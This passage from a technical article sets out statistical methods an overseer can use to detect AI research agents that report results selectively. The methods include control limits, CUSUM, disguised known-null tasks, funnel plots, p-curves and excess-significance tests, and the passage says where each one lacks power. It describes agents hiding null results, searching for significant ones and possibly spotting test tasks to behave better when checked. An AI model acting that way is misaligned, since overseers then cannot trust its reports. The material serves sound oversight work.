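They also distinguish two kinds of overdispersion. In the multiplicative kind, the chance variance is too small by a constant factor, and the limits still narrow as data accumulate. In the additive kind, each agent has its own stable rate, so the limits never become narrower than the spread of those rates. In our example, the two kinds give the same z at 100 questions but diverge as the number of questions grows. The table gives z for an agent whose rate stays at 45%. The agent is flagged only if z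 exceeds 3.23.

| Questions per agent | Chance variation only | Multiplicative overdispersion | Additive overdispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.27 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 400 | 6.55 | 4.63 | 2.93 |

With additive overdispersion, the overseer would need more than 3,000 questions to flag this agent. Additive overdispersion seems more plausible for AI agents because their preferences for particular measures are stable, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that it usually fitted hospital data better too. The choice of model can change who is flagged. In their data on emergency admissions in 2006, Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust later found to have had sustained excess deaths, was above the 99.8% limit under the additive model but not under the multiplicative one.

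Correcting for overdispersion widens the limits, which can also hide the selective reporting that the overseer wants to find. If eight of the 40 agents report selectively to different degrees, they create much of the extra variance, and Winsorizing removes only some of their influence. Before widening the limits, the overseer should look for an explanation of the spread, such as differences in statistical power, and use separate base rates if there is one.

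### Monitoring results as they arrive

An overseer will probably want to check the plot every week instead of waiting for 100 results. But each check is another opportunity for an honest agent to cross the limit by chance, and with enough checks it eventually will. A long record can also hide a recent change. If an agent averages 30% over 400 questions, and then its provider updates the model and the rate rises to 45%, the overall rate after another 100 questions is only 33%, which is well within the limits.

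A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, deals with both problems. It keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a suspicious rate than the honest one. To compare a suspicious rate of 45% with an honest rate of 30%, the overseer adds log(.45/.30), or 0.41, for each positive result and log(.55/.70), or −0.24, for each null result. The score never falls below zero, so a long honest record cannot offset later selective reporting. An honest agent's score tends to fall towards zero, while the score of an agent at 45% rises by about 0.05 per question on average.

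Spiegelhalter and colleagues mention default thresholds of 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm. By a standard approximation, a selective agent with 45% positive results would reach 5 after about 90 questions on average, and an honest agent would reach it about once in 4,000 questions. With 40 honest agents answering 100 questions each, the overseer should expect roughly one false alarm. With a threshold of 3, the overseer would detect the selective agent after about 50 questions but get around eight times as many false alarms.

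The method comes from wartime arms factories, and hospitals now use versions of it to audit surgery, adjusted for how ill each patient was. Spiegelhalter and Best report that a CUSUM could in theory have detected Shipman at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest, although nobody was collecting the necessary death rates at the time.

English regulators later ran such a system across the health service, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe its results. There were 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, and the regulator pursued 42 of them with the hospitals concerned. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts it handled led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan. The Mid Staffordshire trust had been setting off alerts since mid-2007 and repeatedly blamed errors in its data coding, until an investigation that began in March 2008 found the excess deaths and serious organisational failures.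 An overseer of AI agents should expect similar explanations from operators, many of which will be true.

Clinical trial monitoring is a closer parallel, because the misconduct there concerns data. Central statistical monitoring compares each trial site's data with the data from the other sites, and American and European drug regulators recommend it, according to the review *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (De Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a stroke-prevention trial from the 1990s with 7,040 patients at 60 centres. One centre had committed fraud, and most of its 438 patients had never received the trial drugs. An analyst who did not know which centre was fraudulent ran 838 tests on each centre and combined the results into one p-value per centre. Five centres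 had p-values below .05, and the fraudulent one ranked second. The highest-ranked centre simply had older and sicker patients.

De Viron and colleagues, several of whom worked for a company that sells such software, then repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the data. They could flag the fraudulent centre in May 1991, 13 months before the trial's own team ordered a statistical assessment of it. But they used a threshold of .05 for each centre, at which 60 honest centres would produce about three flags. Correcting for the number of centres by dividing .05 by 60 gives a threshold of about .0008. The fraudulent centre had not reached this by February 1992 (p = .001), though it had by December (p = .00005). With the corrected threshold, the software might not have flagged the centre before the trial's team ordered its assessment.

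### When most agents share a skew

Without an outside figure, an overseer can use the agents' average as the base rate, but that average is misleading if many agents report selectively. De Viron and colleagues warn that their method may fail if more than 20% of the data are contaminated, for example because every centre misunderstood the protocol in the same way. Among AI agents, the overseer can end up flagging honest agents as well as missing selective ones. Suppose 30 of the 40 agents report the best of six outcomes and average 46% positive results, while ten honest agents average 30%. The overall average is 42%. After 200 questions each, a typical selective agent is only 1.1 standard errors above this average and a typical honest agent is 3.4 below it, so the overseer would flag the honest agents.

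This worry is realistic because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

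Later work has found similar patterns in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a mean correlation of .77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical .1 to .3 between human forecasters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers judged pairs of answers, and their errors had a correlation of .42, no lower than the correlation between different versions of Gemini. The correlation between leading and open-weight models was only .07.

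Average correlations can also make unanimous mistakes seem rarer than they are. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all gave the wrong answer to 3.3% of one set of questions. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs of language models predicted 0.1%.

Copies of one model add even less independent information. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of .91 between the errors of repeated answers from the same small model on estimation problems. N answers whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent answers, so 30 such answers are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

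These correlations concern which questions models get wrong, so they do not establish that most agents report selectively, or even that they err towards positive results. Tasks with no real effect to find give more direct evidence. All four of Liu's agents, including the open-weight one, gave more false positives than the conventional test. The four agents that Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding led with a significant one between 54% and 98% of the time. Mixing agents from different providers may therefore reduce shared mistakes without removing a shared preference for positive results.

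### Known-null tasks

Known-null tasks give the overseer a standard that does not depend on other agents or on an honest agent's statistical power. On 20 such tasks, an honest agent has a 0.3% chance of getting five or more positive results, compared with about 64% for an agent that reports the best of six independent outcomes. With 40 agents, the chance that at least one honest agent gets five or more is 10%, so the overseer should require at least six to meet the stricter limit of .05/40. That reduces the chance of catching the selective agent to about 44%.

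The overseer can build such a task by shuffling just one column of a real dataset. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) uses this approach to test a method for finding patterns in language models' errors. It shuffles only the errors and leaves the relationships among the other variables intact, so any association the method then finds between the errors and those variables is false. If the original study assigned treatment to whole villages or schools, the overseer has to shuffle villages or schools instead of individuals. Otherwise a sound analysis may no longer have a 5% false-positive rate.

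Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, asked GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, to answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared its answers on the real data with its answers on data in which every column had been shuffled independently. On a dataset about Californian schools, its answers on the real data averaged 55.8, leaning towards yes, but they overlapped too much with its answers on the shuffled data to count as well supported. Shuffling every column is simple and certain to remove the effect, but it also removes the ordinary relationships between variables, such as that between age and illness, and an agent that explores the data might notice that they are missing.

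Even a carefully built null task can contain a usable pattern. In some experiments, Liu created returns by resampling stretches of real data, so some sequences repeated. Several agents' models predicted later returns from these repeats. The predictions worked, so counting them as false positives would have been unfair to the agents. Liu instead based the main error rates on freshly generated random numbers. Before giving null tasks to agents, an overseer should run the registered test on them and check that about 5% of the results are positive.

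An agent can also pass by hardly ever reporting anything, as Sol did with the 5% rule in its prompt. The overseer therefore needs some tasks with a planted effect of known size, and can also use them to estimate the agent's power for the base-rate formula.

The number of runs required limits how often an overseer can do all this. Testing 40 agents on 20 null tasks each takes 800 runs that produce no research, and each new version of an agent needs its own set of runs. Rewolinski and colleagues used 100 null runs for every dataset because they wanted to know how one agent behaved on that dataset's question. An overseer who wants to know an agent's general habits learns more from running it once on each of 20 datasets than from running it 20 times on one.

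The hardest limit to overcome is that an agent might recognise a null task and report more carefully than it normally would. It might notice that a well-known effect has vanished from a familiar dataset, or that the task differs in format from its usual work. Rewolinski and colleagues replaced variable names with generic labels in some runs, and Liu rescaled the data and sometimes reversed their signs. These disguises make a dataset harder to recognise, but they can make the task look artificial if the agent's ordinary data have meaningful names. The overseer can therefore apply the same disguise to ordinary tasks and mix the null tasks in with them. A note in the register can identify the null tasks so that nobody later mistakes their results for findings.

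## Funnel plots of one agent's effect estimates

A funnel plot shows whether an agent's least precise studies report the largest effects, as they would if the agent had hidden unfavourable results. A count of positive results can't show this because it ignores effect sizes. Each point on the plot is one estimate, with effect size on the horizontal axis and standard error on the vertical axis, which is reversed so that the most precise studies are at the top. When all the studies measure the same effect, estimates from large studies lie close to it and those from small studies scatter widely on both sides, so the points form a symmetrical upside-down funnel.

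Suppose an agent evaluates the useless employment programme in trials of three sizes and reports only significant increases. To be reported, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, which requires a larger estimate in a smaller trial.

| People in the trial | Standard error (points) | Smallest estimate reported | Average estimate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
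| 2,000 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 10.2 |

The left side of the funnel is now empty, and the gap is widest at the bottom, where the standard errors are large. Trying several analyses of each dataset has a similar effect. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011) point out in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* that searching through analyses is more likely to turn up a large estimate in a small study, even though the risk of a false positive is the same for studies of any size.

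### Egger's regression

People often disagree about whether a funnel plot looks symmetrical. In *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test* (1997), Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues proposed measuring the asymmetry with a regression:

z = a + b × (1/standard error)

Here z is the estimate divided by its standard error. If every study measures the same effect and nobody selects the results, b estimates that effect and a is zero. A nonzero intercept a is a sign of asymmetry.

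In the example, the average reported estimate is 2.34 standard errors at every trial size, because 2.34 is the mean of a standard normal variable given that it exceeds 1.96. The expected z therefore does not depend on precision, so the intercept is 2.34 and the slope is 0, matching the programme's true effect of zero.

Egger and colleagues tested the method on eight meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, by comparing each with a later large trial of the same treatment. Four meta-analyses disagreed with the later trial, and all four had shown a larger benefit. Three of those four had significantly asymmetric funnel plots, and none of the other four did. This is encouraging, but eight comparisons are few, and the significance threshold was lenient (p < .1).

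### When the agent reports some unfavourable results

The test becomes much weaker if the agent hides most of its unfavourable results instead of all of them. Suppose it reports every significant increase and one in ten of its other results. With no true effects, 2.5% of all its results are significant increases, and it reports another 9.75%. Significant increases therefore make up only about 20% of the reported results. Their mean z is 2.34 and the mean of the rest is −0.06, so the intercept drops to 0.43.

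Michael, in *The Power Functions of Begg's and Egger's Tests for Publication Bias*, derives a formula for the chance of detecting such an intercept. The standard error of the intercept is approximately

√[variance of z × (1 + 1/CV²) / number of estimates]

where CV is the standard deviation of the precisions divided by their mean. A CV of 0.5 would arise if half the studies had nine times as many participants as the other half. The table applies the formula to 30 estimates with this CV, no true effects and a 5% significance threshold. The percentages are approximate, because the formula assumes many studies and a small bias.

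| What the agent reports | Intercept | Standard error of the intercept | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only significant increases | 2.34 | 0.14 | over 99% |
| Significant increases and one in ten other results | 0.43 | 0.53 | 13% |
| The most favourable of six independent outcomes | 1.27 | 0.26 | over 99% |

An overseer would need about 350 estimates for an 80% chance of catching the agent in the second row. The agent in the third row is much easier to catch because its search shifts every result it reports, whereas most of the second-row agent's reported results are ordinary null findings.

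The intercept is also a poor measure of how much an agent hides. *Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?* (2026), a meta-analysis of company ratings, uses a standard scale on which an intercept below 1 counts as little to modest publication bias. An agent that hides nine in ten of its other results would fall in that range.

Simulations have found similar weaknesses. Renkewitz and Keiner (2019), in *How to Detect Publication Bias in Psychological Research*, hid all non-significant results from sets of 5 to 50 studies of a nonexistent effect. On average, Egger's test detected the bias about 20% of the time when studies were of similar size and about 60% when sizes varied more. All six methods they compared did poorly when studies had even a small chance of being published regardless of their results. In *Z-Curve Plot* (2025), selection removed 118 of 300 simulated estimates, but the funnel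 plot showed no clear asymmetry and Egger's test gave a p-value of .21.

*Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) therefore recommends estimating the amount of bias with a confidence interval instead of only testing for it. Even if an honest agent's 30 estimates gave an intercept of exactly zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.8 to 0.8. This interval includes 0.43, so the result could not rule out that the agent was hiding nine in ten of its other results.

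Researchers disagree about whether another measure of asymmetry, the LFK index, does better. *Examining and Interpreting Doi Plot Asymmetry in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Controlled Trials* defends it as more sensitive than Egger's test, but Schwarzer and colleagues found that it was more sensitive only when it also gave more false positives. Both sides agree that its false-positive rate depends on the number of studies, which makes it harder to use for comparing agents with records of different lengths.

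### When each question has a different answer

Funnel plots are hard to use on an agent's record mainly because they were designed for studies of a single effect. An agent may study both employment and blood pressure, and the true effects in its studies may be related to the standard errors for legitimate reasons.

For example, a careful planner uses small samples where large effects are likely. To have 80% power, a study needs a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 6.2 points with 2,000 people and 12.4 points with 500. If a planner designs all of an honest agent's studies this way and predicts the effects correctly, the average z is 2.8 at every sample size. Egger's regression then gives an intercept of 2.8 and a slope of 0, which looks more like selective reporting than the results from the agent that hides everything except significant increases.

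A possible adaptation, which is only a proposal, is to subtract an independent estimate of the same quantity from each of the agent's estimates. The overseer plots this difference against its own standard error:

standard error of the difference = √(agent's standard error² + reference standard error²)

Subtracting the reference estimate from the agent's estimate cancels the true effect, which is in both. An honest agent's differences should therefore scatter around zero, however much the questions vary. If the agent selects favourable results, its differences will tend to be positive, because the chance errors that favoured its estimates will not recur in the reference.

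The overseer could create the reference by holding back a random half of each dataset. After the agent reports, the overseer runs the agent's saved program, unchanged, on that half. In a trial of 2,000 people, the estimate from each half has a standard error of about 3.1 points, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 4.4. If the agent reports a 7-point increase and the estimate from the held-back half is 1.5 points, the difference is 5.5 points, or 1.25 standard errors. A difference that size is unremarkable in one study, but an average difference of 5.5 points over 30 studies would be suspicious.

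The agent must not have access to the held-back data. A published estimate is a poor substitute for an estimate from those data, because the same kind of selection may have inflated it, which could hide the agent's selection. The overseer should also put the differences on a common scale, for example by dividing each by the standard deviation of its outcome. Otherwise, a study of earnings in dollars would appear far less precise than the same study in thousands of dollars.

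Running the agent's own program also ensures that both estimates measure the same thing. In the experiment by Gao and Xiao, the choice between measuring trading volume in dollars and in shares explained nearly all the disagreement about it. For market efficiency, however, matching agents on the most influential choice narrowed the range of their estimates only partly, and in some groups not at all. If the overseer has to use a different analysis for the reference, the differences between honest estimates and the reference will vary by more than their standard errors imply. The overseer could estimate this extra variation by having agents run many plausible analyses of the same data, as *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) does with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap.

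### Testing the average difference

With an independent reference, an honest agent should have an intercept and slope of zero. The overseer can therefore skip the regression and test whether the average z of the differences is zero, which is more powerful. Suppose again that there are no true effects, that the agent reports every significant increase and one in ten other results, and that the agent and the reference each use half the data. With 30 differences, the regression detects the selection about 10% of the time and the test of the average about 30%. With the stricter limit for comparing 40 agents, the overseer would need about 240 differences for an 80% chance of detection. But 30 would almost certainly be enough to catch an agent that always reported the most favourable of six independent outcomes.

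Holding back half the data raises the agent's standard errors by about 40%, which makes real effects harder to find. An overseer could hold back data for only a random sample of questions, as long as the agent does not know which ones.

Neither test works well if the agent prefers clear results in either direction, as GPT-6-Luna did in the immigration study. Sterne and colleagues note that a funnel plot can stay symmetrical when the reported findings point in different directions and the hidden ones point in neither direction. The positive and negative differences also cancel out in the average, but they would be unusually large. If the agent reported only significant results and there were no true effects, the average squared z of the differences would be about 3.3 instead of 1.

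### Standard errors in machine-learning experiments

In a machine-learning experiment, the standard error depends on both the test items and the random seeds, because the same method can score differently when either changes. A seed is the number that determines the random choices made in training, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the examples.

In the earlier example, a method with 70% accuracy on 1,000 test items has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If accuracy also varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, averaging over five seeds contributes a further standard error of 1.5/√5, or about 0.7 points. The combined standard error is √(1.4² + 0.7²), or about 1.6 points. Using 100 seeds would reduce it only to about 1.5, whereas using 10,000 items with the original five seeds would reduce it to about 0.8. An agent that calculates its standard error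 from the seeds alone will make its result look more precise than it is.

If the agent compares two methods on the same items, the standard error depends on how often their results differ. If exactly one method is correct on 100 of 1,000 items, sampling the items gives the difference in accuracy a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Treating the two scores as independent would double it.

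Machine-learning reports do not always give an overseer enough data for a funnel plot. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of more than 2,000 reports, counted how many found an improvement but could not use funnel plots, which require effect sizes. Sample sizes can be informative where they are available. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) discusses studies that used machine learning to predict brain disorders, in which reported accuracy fell as sample size rose. More data should not make a properly trained model less accurate, and the paper attributes the pattern to publication bias and overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of a dataset that do not generalise.

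Some selective reporting in machine learning leaves the funnel plot symmetric. In this example, an agent that reports only the best of five seeds inflates its estimates by about 1.7 points on average, whether the test set is large or small. This shifts the whole funnel sideways, so the intercept in Egger's regression stays near zero and the slope becomes positive. The overseer could detect the shift by rerunning the method with new seeds and new test items and averaging the differences between the reported and new results.

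### Innocent causes of asymmetry

Researchers disputed from the start whether asymmetry was evidence of bias. Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998) replied to Egger and colleagues that the asymmetry in a funnel plot was probably due to true heterogeneity, meaning real differences in effects between studies. Egger and colleagues had already listed this as a possible cause. For instance, larger trials may deliver a treatment less thoroughly, or small trials may recruit higher-risk patients who benefit more. Sterne and colleagues show that combining three groups of studies, each with a symmetrical funnel around its own true effect, can produce an asymmetrical plot.

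The difference plot removes this problem if the agent and the reference use random halves of the same data. It also removes the effect of planning small samples for large effects. A sloppy program that inflates estimates in small samples will usually do so in both halves, so the error will cancel. But if the reference comes from a better analysis, the agent's errors will remain in the difference and may look like selection.

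The standard error can also depend on the estimate. With 1,000 test items, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of 0.7 points, half that of an accuracy of 70%. A funnel plot of accuracy scores can therefore be lopsided even when the agent reports every score, with the highest scores appearing the most precise. Renkewitz and Keiner found that a similar link between a common measure of effect size and its standard error caused too many false alarms, and they recommend transforming the estimates to remove it.

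A contour-enhanced funnel plot adds lines that mark levels of significance, such as p = .05, which can help show whether the missing results would have been significant. Selective reporting is a plausible cause of a gap in the non-significant area, but a gap in the significant area probably has another cause. Sterne and colleagues give the example of magnesium treatment after a heart attack, which appeared to save lives in small trials but not in a very large one. The plot was clearly asymmetrical, but many of the favourable small trials were not significant, so publication bias could not fully explain the asymmetry. Poor methods in the small trials or improvements in standard care were also plausible explanations.

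Sterne and colleagues advise against testing for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, and say the minimum may be much higher when the true effects vary. Even with ten studies, a test can often miss bias. In simulations with no treatment effect, *Publication and related bias in meta-analysis* (2000) found that the regression test, even at the lenient threshold of p < .1, detected moderate bias in only 23.5% of meta-analyses with ten trials and 51.6% of those with 30. For severe bias, the figures were 56.1% and 95.9%. Sterne and colleagues wrote their guidance for randomised trials and say it may not apply to other kinds of research.

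They also advise against the test when all the standard errors are similar, because the regression needs a range of precisions to separate the intercept from the slope. The standard errors may often be similar for an agent that works on datasets of a standard size. The average difference is the better choice for such an agent because it does not need a range of precisions.

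## P-curves and excess-significance tests on one agent's results

An overseer who has an agent's exact p-values can look for selective reporting without holding back any data. One tool is the p-curve, the distribution of the agent's significant p-values (those at or below .05). Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014) proposed it in *P-Curve* to judge whether selective reporting alone could explain a set of published findings.

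### What the shape shows

If every effect is zero and the agent fixed its analyses in advance, the p-curve is flat, with half of the significant p-values below .025.

If the effects are real, the p-values are right-skewed, meaning that they cluster near zero. With 80% power, 89% of the significant ones fall below .025 and only about 3% fall between .04 and .05. The skew appears even when power is low. In studies with 46% power, Simonsohn and colleagues expect about six p-values below .01 for every one between .04 and .05.

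Some kinds of specification search produce a left-skewed curve, with p-values concentrated just below .05. Suppose an agent gets p = .06, adds a control variable, drops an outlier, and stops as soon as p falls below .05. Each analysis resembles the last, so the p-value moves in small steps and tends to stop just under the threshold. Simonsohn and colleagues similarly simulated researchers who started with 20 people in each of two groups and added five to each group whenever the result was not significant, up to 40 per group. When there was no true effect, the significant p-values were skewed towards .05.

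Simonsohn and colleagues also compared two sets of 20 psychology experiments. In one set, the researchers had randomly assigned people to conditions but reported results only after adjusting for another variable. Simonsohn and colleagues suspected that many of these researchers had added the adjustment because the simpler analysis did not give a significant result. As predicted, the p-curve for this set was left-skewed (p = .031), while the curve for the other set was right-skewed.

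### Running the test

1. Take one p-value from each of the agent's reports, the one for the headline finding. Fix the rule for choosing reports in advance.
2. Recompute each p-value from its test statistic, because a report that states only "p < .05" does not give enough detail.
3. Discard the p-values above .05.
4. Divide each remaining p-value by .05. If all the effects are zero, the results are uniform between 0 and 1.
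5. Add up the natural logarithms of these numbers and multiply the total by −2. If all the effects are zero, this statistic has a chi-squared distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are p-values. A large value means that the curve is right-skewed.

For example, Simonsohn and colleagues take p-values of .001, .002 and .04 and divide each by .05 to get .02, .04 and .8. Combining these with Fisher's method gives a chi-square statistic of 14.71 with six degrees of freedom and a p-value of .022, so at least one of the three effects is probably real. A cruder test counts how many significant p-values fall below .025 and compares that count with the number of heads expected from fair coin tosses. If an agent reports five significant results and none of the effects are real, the probability that all five p-values fall below .025 is 3.1%.

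A curve may fail to be significantly right-skewed because it contains too few results. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore also test whether the curve is flatter than studies with 33% power would produce. P-values of .040, .045 and .049 give a curve flatter than that (p = .003), which suggests that the effects are zero or too small for the samples to detect reliably. P-values of .01, .01 and .02 give a significant result on neither test, so they are inconclusive.

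The tests need fewer results than many of the methods above. In simulations, 20 significant results from studies with 50% power almost always gave a right-skewed curve. With 20 false positives and no specification search, the second test correctly classified the curve as too flat in 62% of simulations.

### Selection that a p-curve misses

Suppose two agents get the same results, but one reports them all and the other hides every null result. A p-curve includes only significant results, so both agents have the same p-curve, and an overseer can't use it to find out whether an agent hides null results. Simonsohn and colleagues wanted a method that missing null results wouldn't affect, because they were studying literatures in which an unknown number of them were missing.

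The p-curve also fails when an agent reports the smallest of several independent p-values. If there are k of them and no true effects, the smallest exceeds p only when all k do, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The density of the reported p-value is therefore

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

If an agent runs k independent tests where there is no real effect and reports only the smallest p-value, the p-curve slopes downwards for any k above 1. For k = 6, 26.5% of the reported values are below .05 and 14.1% are below .025, so 53.2% of the significant ones are below .025, compared with 50% for a flat curve. The search therefore looks like weak evidence of a real effect. With 30 significant results, the p-curve test would wrongly indicate real effects about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

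According to *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (Morey and Davis-Stober, 2025), Ulrich and Miller raised this objection in 2015. Simonsohn and colleagues responded with a "half p-curve", which applies the same test only to p-values below .025. This reduces the problem. For the agent with six outcomes, 51.6% of the values below .025 are also below .0125, so the half curve is nearly flat, but it still gives no sign that the agent selected its results.

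Real effects can also make selective reporting hard to detect from a p-curve. Suppose again that half of an agent's questions involve a real effect, which the planned test detects with 80% power. If the agent reports only planned tests, 87% of its significant p-values fall below .025. If it reports the smallest p-value from six independent outcomes, 80% do. Both curves are strongly right-skewed, but selective reporting raises the share of significant results that come from questions with no real effect from 6% to nearly a quarter.

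A left-skewed p-curve is good evidence that an agent searched for significant results, but the lack of one does little to show that the agent reported honestly. *Smart P-Hackers Have File-Drawers and Are Not Detected by Left-Skewed P-Curves* (2021) suggests three reasons why researchers who select results might not produce a left-skewed curve. They may use kinds of search that leave little skew, hide whole studies instead of searching within them, or search mostly to exaggerate real effects.

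### Comparing the number of significant results with power

The excess-significance test can detect hidden null results. Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007), in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, compare the number of significant results with the expected number, which is the sum of the studies' individual powers. Unlike the control-limit plot, this test gives each question its own expected rate, so agents can work on different questions.

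Suppose an agent reports 20 tests, each with a power of .5. We would expect ten significant results. If 18 are significant, the probability of at least that many is

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = .0002

The p-curve would probably raise no concern about the same record. With a power of .5, about 14 of the 18 significant p-values should fall below .025, which makes the curve significantly right-skewed. The effects are real, but the agent has left out most of the tests that failed to detect them.

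An agent that hides nine in ten of its null results would average just over 18 significant results in 20 reports. With the stricter limit for comparing 40 agents, the overseer would flag it about 73% of the time. An agent that hides half of its null results would average 13, and the overseer would flag it only 2% of the time.

Ioannidis and Trikalinos found a clear or possible excess of significant results in six of eight large meta-analyses. They call the test exploratory and list selective analysis, unpublished studies and fabricated data among the possible causes of an excess.

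The test depends on a good estimate of power, which the overseer should not take from the agent's own results. If power is .5, the true effect is 1.96 standard errors from zero, but the significant estimates average 2.76 standard errors because that average excludes the low estimates. An overseer who took 2.76 for the true effect would put the power at .79 and expect nearly 16 significant results out of 20. The probability of 18 or more would then be .17 instead of .0002. If the overseer used only the significant increases from the useless employment programme, tests of that programme would appear to have a power of .65.

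An estimate from held-back data avoids this bias but is noisy, and the noise pulls estimates of power towards .5. If the true power is .8 and the held-back sample is as large as the agent's, the estimated power averages .72. Over 100 questions, an honest agent with 80 significant results would then seem to have eight more than expected. The overseer can reduce the noise by averaging effects over similar questions. On tasks with a planted effect, the overseer already knows the power.

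The overseer also has to allow for questions with no real effect, by comparing the agent's share of significant results with the share expected given the base rate of real effects. When half of the questions have no real effect, even the agent that reports the best of six outcomes gets fewer significant results than its 80% power implies, so a test that assumes every effect is real would find no excess.

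Simonsohn and colleagues object that the excess-significance test can find an excess where there is none if true effects differ between studies. This is a serious problem when the overseer applies one average effect to every question, and a good reason to estimate power separately for different kinds of question. They also object that the test does not show whether any of the findings are true, but that matters less to an overseer who wants to know whether the agent selects its results.

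### Tests for p-values just below .05

*Detecting p-hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2019) shows that for most common tests, the p-curve never rises as p increases if there is no selection, whatever the mixture of true effects. A bump just below .05 is therefore evidence of selection.

The simplest test for a bump compares two neighbouring intervals, such as .040 to .045 and .045 to .050. The upper interval should not contain more p-values than the lower one, except by chance. But the test uses very little of an agent's record. If an honest agent answers 400 questions, half of them with a real effect and 80% power, only about seven p-values will fall between .04 and .05. The result would be significant only if all seven were in the upper interval.

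Another common test, the caliper test, counts test statistics just above and just below the significance threshold. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, advise against it because true effects alone can create a hump in the distribution of test statistics.

They also show that many searches leave no bump in the p-curve. They distinguish a researcher who stops on reaching a target p-value, such as .05, from one who runs every analysis and takes the smallest p-value, and the same mathematics applies to an AI agent. Stopping at a target usually creates a sudden drop in the curve at .05, but a bump only in special cases. If the agent tries one dataset and then an independent one, there is no bump, whatever the true effect. If it tries two regressions whose test statistics have a correlation of .99, and the true effect is zero, then by their formula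 p-values just below .05 are about one and a half times as common as those near .01.

Taking the smallest p-value usually creates neither a drop at .05 nor a bump. Elliott and colleagues' tests can detect it only through upper limits on the height of an honest p-curve. For example, no effect size puts more than about 21% of an honest agent's p-values between .05 and .15. That share peaks at an intermediate effect size, because larger effects move more p-values below .05 and smaller ones move more above .15. A mixture of effect sizes cannot exceed the limit either.

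If an agent reports only the smallest of six independent p-values for each question, 36% of its reported p-values will fall between .05 and .15 when there are no true effects. An overseer would need about 50 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting this selection. If half the questions have real effects and 80% power, the share drops to 24%, and the overseer would need more than 1,000 reports. The agent must also report its null results, or there will be no p-values in this range to count.

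Elliott and colleagues conclude that tests for p-hacking can have quite low power, and that their power depends heavily on the kind of search and the true effects. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) is more pessimistic. It compares eight tests on two kinds of p-hacking, using simulations based on real medical trials. The p-curve test and six tests from Elliott and colleagues had no meaningful ability to detect either kind, even when the simulation used the smallest p-value from all seven. Only a newer method, the projection test, detected both kinds while keeping false alarms at the intended rate.

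These results do not rule out better tests. The same paper notes that Kudrin proposed three tests in 2025 that can have high power in his own simulations, but it does not compare them with the projection test. Elliott and colleagues add that the tests become more powerful when null results are also missing. The tests then cannot distinguish a search for significant results from hidden null results, but an overseer can treat both as selective reporting and use the logs to tell them apart.

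### The dispute over the p-curve's statistics

Morey and Davis-Stober argue that researchers should stop using the p-curve tests in their current form. Much of their criticism concerns a change that Simonsohn and colleagues made in 2015. In step 5, the newer version converts each rescaled p-value to a score on the normal distribution and adds the scores, instead of adding logarithms. A p-value just below .05 becomes a very large score in the wrong direction, which can cancel the rest of the evidence.

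In one example, three studies have test statistics of 4, 3.4 and 1.964, and the newer test indicates real effects (p = .048). Rounding 1.964 to 1.96 raises the test's p-value to .198. The half p-curve has the same problem at its .025 cutoff. If a study's p-value falls from just above .025 to just below it, the study provides slightly stronger evidence, but the overall verdict can change from "real effects" to "no conclusion".

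Morey and Davis-Stober also think that users read too much into the results. A right-skewed curve justifies only the conclusion that at least one effect is not zero, yet some papers treat it as a sign that a whole literature is of good quality. They found that 84% of the p-curves in 186 papers citing the 2015 version gave a significant result for real effects. Only 4% gave the opposite result, where the test for real effects was not significant but the test against 33% power was.

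Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, agrees that the method can have these properties but argues that they rarely matter. He simulated sets of about ten significant results and lowered every p-value by .001. This weakened the p-curve's evidence, when it should have strengthened it, in 0.2% to 2.8% of cases. He then added a p-value of .04988 to each set, which reduced the test's power by 0.1 to 5 percentage points. A study with 35% power has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing a p-value that close to .05. The p-curve software also shows how the result changes when the user drops the most extreme p-values.

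He defends the 2015 version because it gives less weight to a single tiny p-value, which could come from an error or fraud. With one p-value of .000001 and four of .045, the older version finds real effects (p = .012) and the 2015 version does not (p = .68).

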